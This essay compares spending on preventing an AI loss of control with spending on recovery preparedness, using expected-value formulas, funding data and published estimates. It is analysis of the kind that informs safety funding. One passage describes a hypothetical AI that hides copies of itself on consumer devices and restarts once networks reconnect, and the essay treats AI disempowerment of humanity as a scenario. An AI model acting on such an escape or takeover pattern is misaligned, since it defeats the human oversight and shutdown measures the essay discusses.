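# The cost-effectiveness of preparing to recover from an AI catastrophe compared with preventing one

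## What is being compared, and how the calculation works

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. To reduce the harm from such an event, governments, companies and donors can spend money on prevention, which lowers its probability, or on recovery preparedness, which raises the chance that people survive it and rebuild. A cost-effectiveness comparison estimates how much good the same sum would do if spent on each.

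Prevention consists mainly of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, gives examples such as examining a model's internal components for dangerous tendencies (interpretability), using one AI system to supervise another (scalable oversight), and reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Prevention also includes governance, such as rules on what an AI system may do in power grids, financial systems, and other settings where a failure would hurt many people.

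Recovery preparedness is more like civil defence. A refuge, such as a self-sufficient underground shelter with a permanent crew, keeps a small group alive through a global catastrophe so that they can help rebuild. Resilience measures serve the whole population and include backup food production, communications that work without the internet, response plans and stores of technical knowledge. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand a global catastrophe, found that researchers call for more spending on food security, national risk assessments and international agreements. It also found no place on Earth resilient to every hazard it covered. Those hazards included nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks and pandemics, but not a loss of control to AI.

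In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that work on loss of control deals almost exclusively with prevention. His own framework covers what happens after control is lost, and it shows why ordinary civil defence would matter even if the AI never attacked a farm or a hospital. To stop a system that has spread across many computers, people might have to shut down data centres, then networks, and in the worst case electricity, which could affect billions of people. He therefore gives priority to food, medicine and power. Food seems easiest to him because researchers have already studied how to feed people through a catastrophe, although he finds that no state has acted on their work.

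### Three ways a loss of control can end

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as having "no clear path to regaining control". This includes cases where people passively hand over control as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

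The definition covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible, and this distinction matters when comparing prevention with preparedness. Gruetzemacher bases his whole classification on it, with plans for response and recovery needed in the extremely costly cases but useless in the impossible ones. He adds that the impossible cases need not kill anyone and could instead leave humanity marginalized indefinitely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can make a society collapse with neither humans nor AI in charge.

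Put together, these points give three outcomes. Each has a share of the total probability of loss of control, and the shares add up to one:

- **Extinction** (share *e*): everyone dies.
- **Disempowerment** (share *d*): people live, but under an AI that keeps power.
- **Partial loss of control** (share *r*): the AI's hold ends, because people stop it or because it fails, and a damaged society remains.

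Estimates of the shares vary widely, and preparedness is much more useful for some outcomes than for others. Backup food and communications help after a partial loss of control. A refuge might let some people survive what would otherwise be an extinction. Neither does much about disempowerment, because neither takes power back from an AI, so this kind of spending has almost no value in the cases that fall under *d*.

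Recovery requires survivors to rebuild a technological civilization and direct its future themselves, so survival alone is not enough. People who survive but are disempowered have not recovered, and neither have survivors of a collapse who never rebuild. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe a world that never rebuilds, where a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided eventually causes human extinction.

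Recovery from an AI catastrophe is also harder because the AI that caused it may still exist. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical system that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When people begin to reconnect their networks, the program restarts the system, and they have to fight it again after it has learned from its defeat. He also argues that speed alone is a poor measure of recovery. In his view, a society that restores its infrastructure quickly but concentrates power or closes off its later choices has recovered badly. Counting the people alive a year after the event would miss both the risk of a restart and these flaws in the recovery.

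### Units

The most common unit in this field is dollars per basis point of existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, and a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. In 2021, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss which donations do the most good, asked how much money it would be rational to give up to remove one basis point of this risk, and used asteroids as an example. If the chance that an asteroid destroys humanity this century is about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, then even a complete defence against asteroids is worth only about one per cent of the value of removing a full basis point. If every realistic option costs far more than that, the money should go elsewhere.

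SoGive, an organisation that assesses charities, later collected the replies in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* and found them clustered around $1 billion. It also found that most respondents hadn't made clear whether they meant a basis point per century or a basis point in every year of the century. A basis point every year for a century adds up to roughly one percentage point, so the two readings differ by a factor of about one hundred.

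Those replies confuse the value of reducing existential risk by one basis point with the cost of the cheapest way to do it, as NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He values his headphones at between $6,000 and $100,000 in health and productivity, but he would be foolish to pay $6,000 when excellent ones sell for under $500. A donor choosing between prevention and preparedness has already decided that the future is worth protecting. The donor needs to know which option protects it at a lower cost, and the total value of the future is irrelevant to that comparison.

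Dollars per life is a more familiar unit. With eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths. Charities in poor countries can save a life for roughly $5,000, the benchmark NunoSempere uses, so at that price averting one basis point is worth $4 billion. One reply to the 2021 question reached $3.5 billion in much the same way. But the unit is misleading for comparing recovery with prevention, because it leaves out the future generations that a refuge is meant to make possible. A refuge that costs $100 million and houses a hundred people costs a million dollars per life, even if the catastrophe is certain and the refuge works perfectly. Counting lives also makes disempowerment look like a success, because everyone survives.

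Measuring the share of long-term value saved per dollar avoids both problems. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure, calling it the increase in "far future potential" per dollar. Reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point saves one basis point of long-term value. The same reduction in the risk of a catastrophe from which people sometimes recover saves a little less, and the calculation has to account for the difference.

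### The comparison, step by step

The calculation gives a future without a catastrophe a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future in which civilization collapses and recovers has a value *v*, which may be close to 1 or well below it, depending on the society the survivors build. The simplest version also gives failed recovery and permanent disempowerment a value of 0.

Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe and *R* the chance of recovery after a partial loss of control. If nobody spends anything more, the expected value of the future is

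1 − p + p · r · R · v

The 1 − *p* covers the futures in which nothing happens. The rest covers those in which control is lost, the AI's hold ends (*r*), people recover (*R*), and the result is worth *v*. A catastrophe therefore destroys less than everything. On average it destroys

L = 1 − r · R · v

Prevention lowers *p* by some amount Δp, and each unit of probability removed saves *L*:

gain from prevention = Δp · L

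Resilience measures leave *p* alone and raise *R* by ΔR. This helps only if the catastrophe occurs and only in the share *r* of cases, so it adds p · r · ΔR · v. A refuge works on the extinction cases. Let *s* be the chance that it survives an event that kills everyone outside, and *g* the chance that its occupants can then rebuild, which requires among other things that the AI has failed, departed or lost interest in them. The refuge adds p · e · s · g · v. Together:

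gain from preparedness = p · v · (r · ΔR + e · s · g)

It may seem that someone who expects catastrophe should favour preparedness and someone who does not should favour prevention. Whether that is so depends on how prevention works. Suppose a research programme removes a fixed fraction *f* of the risk, because it would avert, say, one in every hundred of the ways in which control could be lost. Then Δp equals f · p, both gains contain *p* as a factor, and it cancels. For equal sums of money, preparedness does more good when

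v · (r · ΔR + e · s · g) > f · (1 − r · R · v)

The comparison no longer depends on the probability of catastrophe. Two people who put that probability at 2 per cent and 40 per cent should divide their money in the same way if they agree about everything else, most importantly the mix of *e*, *d* and *r*.

The proviso matters because pessimists about AI often believe both that alignment is very hard, which implies a small *f*, and that a hostile AI would leave nothing to rebuild, which implies a small *r*. The first belief favours preparedness and the second favours prevention, and neither *f* nor *r* can be reliably inferred from *p*. If prevention instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of basis points whatever the starting risk, then *p* does not cancel, and a higher probability of catastrophe favours preparedness.

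A small example shows the sizes involved. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Let *p* be 10 per cent, with half of the catastrophes ending in extinction, 30 per cent in disempowerment and 20 per cent in a damaged society. That society has an even chance of recovery, and a recovered civilization is worth 0.8. A preparedness programme costing $100 million raises the chance of recovery by five percentage points and builds a refuge with a 1 per cent chance of surviving an otherwise fatal event, after which its occupants have an even chance of rebuilding. The gain is

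0.10 × 0.8 × (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.001

or ten basis points of long-term value, at $10 million each. Eight of the ten come from the resilience measures and two from the refuge. If the same $100 million spent on prevention removes 1 per cent of the risk, *p* falls by a tenth of a percentage point, each unit of which saves 0.92, and the gain is 9.2 basis points at about $10.9 million each. The two come out almost level, and the table shows what happens when the assumptions move.

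| Assumption changed | Gain from preparedness (basis points) | Gain from prevention (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Probability of catastrophe doubles to 20% | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Partial loss falls to 5% of cases, disempowerment rises to 45% | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Partial loss rises to 50%, extinction falls to 30%, disempowerment to 20% | 21.2 | 8.0 |

Doubling the probability of catastrophe doubles the gains from both preparedness and prevention, so their ranking stays the same. Changing the mix of catastrophes while holding total risk constant moves preparedness from less than half as good as prevention to more than two and a half times as good.

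Valuing disempowerment at zero is a debatable simplification. If life under an AI has some value, a catastrophe destroys less than *L*, so prevention is worth less. The gain from preparedness stays the same, because neither the food stores nor the refuge changes how many cases end in disempowerment.

### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach a similar structure from a more general starting point. They ask why so many harmful processes occur and so few threaten extinction, and answer that three layers of defence stand in the way. People avoid most dangerous activities or stop them early (prevention). When harm begins anyway, they act together to keep it from becoming global (response). If that fails too, humanity is large and scattered, and some survivors may be able to rebuild (resilience). A process causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so

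probability of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

If the three layers have a 20, 50 and 10 per cent chance of failing, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent. Halving any one of these chances halves the risk, but equal cuts in percentage points have different effects. Taking ten points off the failure rate of prevention halves the risk, while taking ten points off the failure rate of response reduces it by only a fifth. The authors therefore advise asking which probability can be halved the most times for a given amount of money. *p* disappears from the comparison above for the same reason, since a proportional cut in one factor reduces the product by the same proportion, whatever the size of the other factors.

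This advice may count against refuges, because a failure probability near 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. The authors give the example of a large asteroid after impact, when response is almost bound to fail and money should go to deflection or food security instead. They class a hostile AI as an "agency risk", in which an adversary deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate the survivors' plans. Resilience might then fail 98 times in 100, and halving that figure would require raising the chance of recovery from 2 per cent to 51. Raising it from 2 per cent to 3 would cut the total risk by about 1 per cent, the same reduction as lowering prevention's failure rate from 10 per cent to 9.9. The authors do not conclude that resilience is hopeless against such an opponent, and they mention permanently staffed underground refuges as a possible help.

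The comparison formula has no separate term for the middle layer, which may matter a good deal for AI. Gruetzemacher proposes fitting power stations with physical shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass, and building robots that stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorization. Such measures would move some cases from extinction and disempowerment into the group where the AI's hold ends, though they would neither prevent the loss of control nor feed anyone afterwards. If they raise *r* by Δr, the gain is p · Δr · R · v. In the invented example, moving five cases in a hundred would be worth 20 basis points, twice as much as the whole preparedness programme. Gruetzemacher calls these measures resilience, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would probably classify some of them as response. Counting them as preparedness will make a preparedness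 budget look better.

The paper that presents the layered model acknowledges that it covers only extinction, not other permanent losses, and that it ignores interactions between layers, such as a response that weakens a later defence. The first omission is large for AI, because the model would count an event that leaves everyone alive but powerless as a success for the resilience layer. The model alone also doesn't justify funding all three layers. That recommendation depends on diminishing returns, since money does more good in another layer once the best opportunities in the first run out. According to the paper, the recommendation tends to hold only when the total budget is fairly large. A small donor may do best to fund a single layer.

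### The next dollar and the average dollar

Because returns diminish, a cost-effectiveness estimate must specify whether it measures the average or the marginal return. The average return is all the good a programme does divided by all the money it has received. The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar, which can be far lower once a field has funded its easiest opportunities. Funders who take the distinction seriously move money between areas until the marginal returns are equal. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes this as the practice of the large funder Open Philanthropy, which reallocates money when an additional dollar would do more good in another area.

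How fast do returns fall? A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives this from ignorance. Suppose a problem will yield once people have spent a certain amount on it, and nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It might be anywhere between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is then

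ln(z / $1 million) / ln(1,000)

so that the first $10 million gives one chance in three and the first $100 million two in three. The slope of this curve, which is the value of the next dollar, is proportional to 1/*z*. Seen from the start, the million dollars that follows the first ten million has about a 1.4 per cent chance of solving the problem, and the million that follows the first hundred million about 0.14 per cent. If people have actually spent the money and failed, they can rule out the easy possibilities, and the figures rise to about 2.2 and 0.43 per cent. Returns still fall, though less steeply. A different description of ignorance, the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, also gives a marginal return that varies as one over the total.

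*Areas of endeavour*, a later essay by Cotton-Barratt in the same series, extends the argument to whole fields. If a field contains many problems whose difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, then each tenfold increase in spending solves a similar number of problems and brings a similar benefit. He tested this rule on an imaginary field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. The rule predicts that the marginal return after 1,000 units of work will be a fifth of the return after 200. When he assumed that people work on all the problems at once, it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the rule predicts a halving, the return fell by a factor of only 1.4, because few problems were left and effort concentrated on them. He expects the approximation to hold in the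 middle of a field's life and to break down near its beginning or end.

Under logarithmic returns, the choice between prevention and preparedness depends partly on the ratio of what has already been spent on each. Suppose prevention has received $3 billion and preparedness $30 million. Doubling preparedness spending would cost one hundredth as much as doubling prevention spending, so the next dollar does more good in preparedness if a doubling there does more than one hundredth as much good as a doubling of prevention. Someone who thinks doubling prevention would do fifty times as much good as doubling preparedness would therefore still put the next dollar into preparedness. If preparedness had already received $200 million, the same person would put it into prevention.

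Published comparisons sometimes set the average return on one kind of spending against the marginal return on the other. Denkenberger and colleagues compared the average return on an initial programme of preparedness for a loss of industry with the marginal return on AI safety research after $3 billion of spending. The preparedness programme was roughly $30 million in one of their models and $50 million in the other. This comparison is a fair way to decide whether a small new programme deserves funding ahead of a small addition to a large field, but it is a poor guide to spending after that. If returns are logarithmic from the first million onwards, the average over a $30 million programme is about three and a half times the return on its last dollar.

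The logarithmic rule is weakest for preparedness against a loss of control to AI, because the field has hardly begun. The rule makes the value of an extra dollar proportional to one over the total already spent, so taken literally it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. The derivation also excludes much of the work. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts research, whose difficulty nobody can guess, with tasks that repeat known steps and have a predictable cost. Building shelters and storing grain are mostly tasks of the second kind. Because a half-built refuge protects nobody, the early returns on such work come in lumps, and an estimate has to start from what a particular project costs and what it would do.

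## What spending on alignment and governance is estimated to buy

The case for prevention depends on *f*, the fraction of the risk that a given sum of money removes, and nobody has measured it. NunoSempere points out that a randomized trial would need several copies of the world, each following a different strategy. The evidence is therefore indirect. Economists have modelled how much society ought to spend, and a few people in philanthropy have guessed how much it costs to reduce the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

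### Current spending

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as large as the 2024 total.

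The donors listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field, together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because funders often give through one another, so some money is counted twice, and several of the 2026 entries are targets. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, compared with the funder's own $351 million, because Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two whole funds. The second-largest entry for 2026 is an estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people, so part of the money looks more like preparedness than prevention.

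Public bodies work with smaller budgets. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems, but did not say how many years the money would cover (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute's earlier funding was £100 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, and the European Union's AI Office began with €46.5 million. In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST (2026) wants to increase funding for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027.

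AI companies may well spend more than all of this on making their own models safe, but that spending is hard to separate from the rest of their research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of how a leading AI company divides its computing power, and assumes that 5 per cent goes to safety research. Gan also notes OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but neither figure measures actual spending.

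Donors expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which is about 0.002 per cent of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion.

### Jones's model of the right budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones says he thinks society should spend far more. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so Jones reasons that people should be willing to pay a comparable amount to avoid it.

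His model has a person divide income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-off risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Each dollar spent on safety costs some consumption now and slightly improves the odds of living out the rest of one's life. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth the same in either use. Jones rearranges that condition into

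s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* now stands for the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, expressed in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, which gives a ratio of around 180.

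For a cautious first answer, Jones supposes that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its level, and that the risk itself is 1 per cent. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so it could be right to spend at least 1.8 per cent of GDP. The sum counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to future generations.

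The fuller version lets returns diminish. In the baseline, half of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending, and each full year's worth of GDP halves what remains of the other half. If society spends *G* years' worth of GDP in total, the risk that remains is

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^G)

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which makes *G* 1.58 and reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care modestly about one future generation.

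Because nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The average result was 8.1 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the runs the best amount was zero, and the reason is easy to see from a condition he derives. Society should spend nothing if

(share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates) × (length of the period in years) × (what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

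In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. So the best budget is zero if the initial risk is low enough or spending is ineffective enough.

These detailed results come from the March 2025 draft. The abstract of Jones's later published chapter keeps the main claim, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) repeats that the average was just over 8 per cent and that a third of runs came out at zero, and puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion.

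The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life it assumes. Someone with $56,000 a year who gives up 15.8 per cent of it for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the ten years of sacrifice as one, a mismatch of units that seems to explain the gap. If all ten years count, the length of the period drops out of the condition for zero spending, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in the baseline is zero.

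Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is larger. With the other baseline values unchanged, and without the rounding in the condition above, spending is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Spreading the cost over a decade also reduces the cautious first estimate, from 1.8 per cent of GDP a year to 0.18 per cent. In the United States that would still be about $56 billion a year, about thirty times what the donors in Manifund's list expect to give worldwide.

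Even a flawless version of Jones's model would be of limited use to a donor choosing between prevention and preparedness, because it yields a total budget for society and assumes how well the money works. The baseline removes 33 basis points of risk for about $49 trillion, or roughly $1.5 trillion per basis point, but Jones chose the figures behind that price for illustration. The result also depends on the shape of his curve, on which the first dollar removes only three times as much risk as the last dollar of the baseline budget. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar added to the present $1.85 billion a year would remove more than two thousand times as much risk as a dollar added to a budget of $4.9 trillion. The next dollar for alignment research could therefore be very cost-effective even if spending Jones's full budget would be a poor use of money.

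Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure by a different method. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid the existential risk from AI, even at the lowest probabilities that experts give, around 1 per cent. But their estimate is for eliminating the risk completely, which no research programme offers.

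### Dollars per basis point

NunoSempere tried to estimate what safety research has actually achieved. He published the work in July 2026, though he wrote it some years earlier for SoGive, and its inputs describe a much smaller field. He takes the total reduction in existential risk that the AI safety community has brought about and divides it into what the community has cost:

price of a basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) / basis points removed

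He estimates that the community has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked in it for an average of three to seven years so far. He assumes their work reduces existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points (1 to 200 basis points). This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

Most of the inputs could be counted, but the reduction in risk is a personal judgement, and it alone varies by a factor of 200. NunoSempere set the lower end by judging that the reduction was not completely insignificant. He thought it was definitely below 5 per cent, so he chose 2 per cent as a reasonable upper bound. SoGive's editors suspected that the effect was larger, the community smaller and the careers shorter, all of which would make a basis point of risk reduction cheaper, although they also thought that each person cost more.

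This model's "best guess" depends heavily on which average one uses. The median price is $26.7 million per basis point. The mean is about $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the community achieved almost nothing, which made the price extremely high. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean number of basis points per dollar rather than either of these. NunoSempere reports this as 0.136 per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point.

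His post also gathers figures for what a basis point is worth to a funder, rather than what it costs. Linch Zhang, replying to the 2021 forum question, would have paid between $100 million and $1 billion for a basis point, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available. Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point, to work out when reducing existential risk would beat its spending on global health and development.

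NunoSempere proposes his own lower and upper limits on the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point. The lower limit, about $5.4 million, is the money available to reduce existential risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, divided by the total risk, which he put at 7 to 30 per cent. At that price the available money would be just enough to remove all the risk, so he thinks funders should take any opportunity at least as cheap. The upper limit, about $3 billion, is based on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 100 per cent to zero. He considers this about the most humanity could do, so an approach that costs more per basis point could not solve the problem even with the whole world's effort.

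| Figure | Dollars per basis point | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, AI safety community | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Estimate of effect, averaged over all past work |
| NunoSempere, lower limit | $5.4 million | Willingness to pay, from available money and total risk |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Willingness to pay, by intuition |
| NunoSempere, upper limit | About $3 billion | Ceiling on willingness to pay |
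| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | Willingness to pay, compared with global health |
| Jones, baseline | About $1.5 trillion | Assumed effect, averaged over the whole budget |

Jones's implied price is about 500 times NunoSempere's upper limit. The gap comes mostly from their disagreement about whether money can reduce the risk at all, and has little to do with the size of the risk.

Only NunoSempere's range for the safety community is an estimate of what past work bought. It runs from less than a tenth of a basis point to 56 basis points removed per $100 million. The hypothetical preparedness programme, which saved ten basis points for the same sum, falls within that range, so the range is too wide to settle the comparison with preparedness.

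### A model of safety compute

Gan's model, from November 2026, relates the effect of safety work to computing power. It follows one company through an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. At the start, the company uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so early research protects more than late research.

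Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety, most heavily near the beginning. Customers lose services worth about two months of their normal use. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise have been 75 per cent, it falls to 51 per cent; if it would have been 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. For the same loss to customers, the reduction in percentage points is more than twice as large in the first case. But in both cases the cumulative hazard, the total danger that a society passes through over the period, drops by nearly half.

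That pattern resembles the case in which prevention removes a fixed fraction of the risk and the probability of catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. At such high probabilities, though, the fraction varies, from 32% of the risk (24 points out of 75) to 44% (11 out of 25). The resemblance also arises partly because Gan's model has knowledge multiply the danger by some factor below one. Gan calibrated the danger on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as a conditional scenario. The results estimate how much safety compute could be worth if the research done with it works about as well as that group supposes, but they are not independent evidence that it does.

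### The next dollar

NunoSempere's figure is an average over everything the safety community had done. The middle of his ranges implies that this work had cost about $800 million by the time he wrote. Donors' giving in 2025 and 2026 adds some $2.4 billion, which would quadruple the total. The new total would be close to the $3 billion at which Denkenberger and colleagues evaluate marginal spending on AI safety. If returns are logarithmic, an additional dollar now achieves about a quarter as much as it did when NunoSempere wrote.

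The loss may be smaller. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), more capable AI had made safety experiments easier by early 2025, and the field had become limited more by money and people than by a shortage of useful research to do. Coefficient Giving responded by raising its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A logarithmic curve describes returns when people work through a fixed set of problems. If tools improve or new problems become open to study, the curve shifts, and more spending need not reduce the return per dollar.

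At least for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, staff are now a tighter limit than money. It wrote in September 2026 that staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers expects a new colleague to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that colleague, the grantmaker writes, the money would usually go unspent. The post is a job advertisement, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. But if money is already waiting for someone to approve it, another dollar given to the same funder buys nothing until the staff arrive.

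For smaller donors, money can be scarcer than vetted projects. Manifund describes a 2026 round that drew 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 received money. This left dozens of vetted projects unfunded, so a donor with a little time could still have found a use for an extra dollar. The cost-effectiveness of the marginal dollar thus depends on who gives it and whether they can find and check projects themselves.

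The shortage of talent also makes the work more expensive. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries and more computing power, and some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. NunoSempere's ceiling of $150,000 per person looks out of date for such people. If a researcher's yearly cost doubles and the research stays the same, a basis point costs twice as much.

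However, some early, cheap grants have had encouraging results. In 2019 the funder now called Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that trained programmers for safety research. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. That is an impressive return in careers, but converting careers into basis points of risk reduction still requires the same guess about effect that accounts for most of the width of NunoSempere's range. The most successful early grant in a field is also weak evidence of how well the next one will do.

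### Whether safety work can do harm

Every estimate so far assumes that safety spending lowers the risk or at worst wastes money. NunoSempere gives more weight than most to the chance that it has raised the risk. People who warn that AI could become extraordinarily powerful also advertise that power, and some who hear them may care more about profit than about the danger. He notes that the rationality community, where worries about AI spread early, played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted more competitors. His price range models only the positive side of the community's work, because he considers technical research relatively harmless.

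He considers limiting grants to research with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, but admits that this would not stop safety work from drawing attention to AI. A donor could also accept some chance of doing damage as an unavoidable part of acting. His most persuasive reply is that AI already has the attention. Safety work receives more than a billion dollars a year, and AI companies' revenues are growing at a rate that Coefficient Giving calls unprecedented, so another alignment grant seems unlikely to alert an investor who had overlooked the industry. If this harm was real, it lowered the average return on past spending much more than it lowers the return on the next dollar.

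Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can do more direct harm if it also makes the model more useful and so speeds up the development of the next one. Gan models such spillovers and finds that they matter because they change what must be given up for a safety policy. If safety research does not affect capabilities, a regulator who does not yet know how the research works loses little by committing a fixed share of computing power to it. If the research also advances capabilities, the regulator has to learn how strong that effect is before knowing which policies are feasible.

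Faster progress is not always worse in this model. Part of the danger comes from each month a powerful system is in use, and a slower company spends more months at every level of capability. Another part comes with each step up in capability, whatever the speed. A spillover shortens the exposure but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, so whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

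Even a moderate chance of harm can reverse a close comparison. In the invented example, $100 million of prevention removed 1 per cent of the risk and saved 9.2 basis points. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the same programme instead adds 1 per cent to the risk, the expected reduction falls to 0.4 per cent and the gain to 3.7 basis points, well under half of what the preparedness programme achieved. Stockpiling food is unlikely to speed up AI development, which is an advantage when the direct estimates are so uncertain.

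### Governance

None of these figures covers governance separately. NunoSempere's range is for technical research. He suggests that GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, would be comparatively easy to model because it has clearly explained how its work is meant to have an effect, but he does not model it. Jones treats all mitigation as one kind of spending. The funding totals don't separate governance either, because Manifund sorts them by donor rather than by type of work.

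Cost per basis point is also a poor measure of governance if it counts only what donors and governments pay. Gan's reallocation of computing power is a form of governance, in which a regulator makes a company do more safety research than it otherwise would. The public cost might be a few salaries, while customers lose two months' worth of services. A donor who helped bring about such a rule for $10 million could report a very low cost per basis point, because other people would bear almost all of the cost. Similarly, the 4 per cent of GDP in Jones's Covid comparison was mostly activity that did not take place.

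Whether to include that wider cost depends on who is choosing. A philanthropist with a fixed budget can reasonably ignore it and consider only what the budget achieves. A government deciding between rules for AI companies and reserves of food has to count the lost services as well, so it would find governance less cost-effective than the philanthropist does. Both would have to multiply the estimated benefit by the chance that the campaign for a rule succeeds and the chance that companies obey it. Compliance would be hard to check because, as Gan points out, an inspector can detect how much computing power a company has much more easily than whether the company is using it for safety or for capability.

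## Models that compare resilience measures with AI safety

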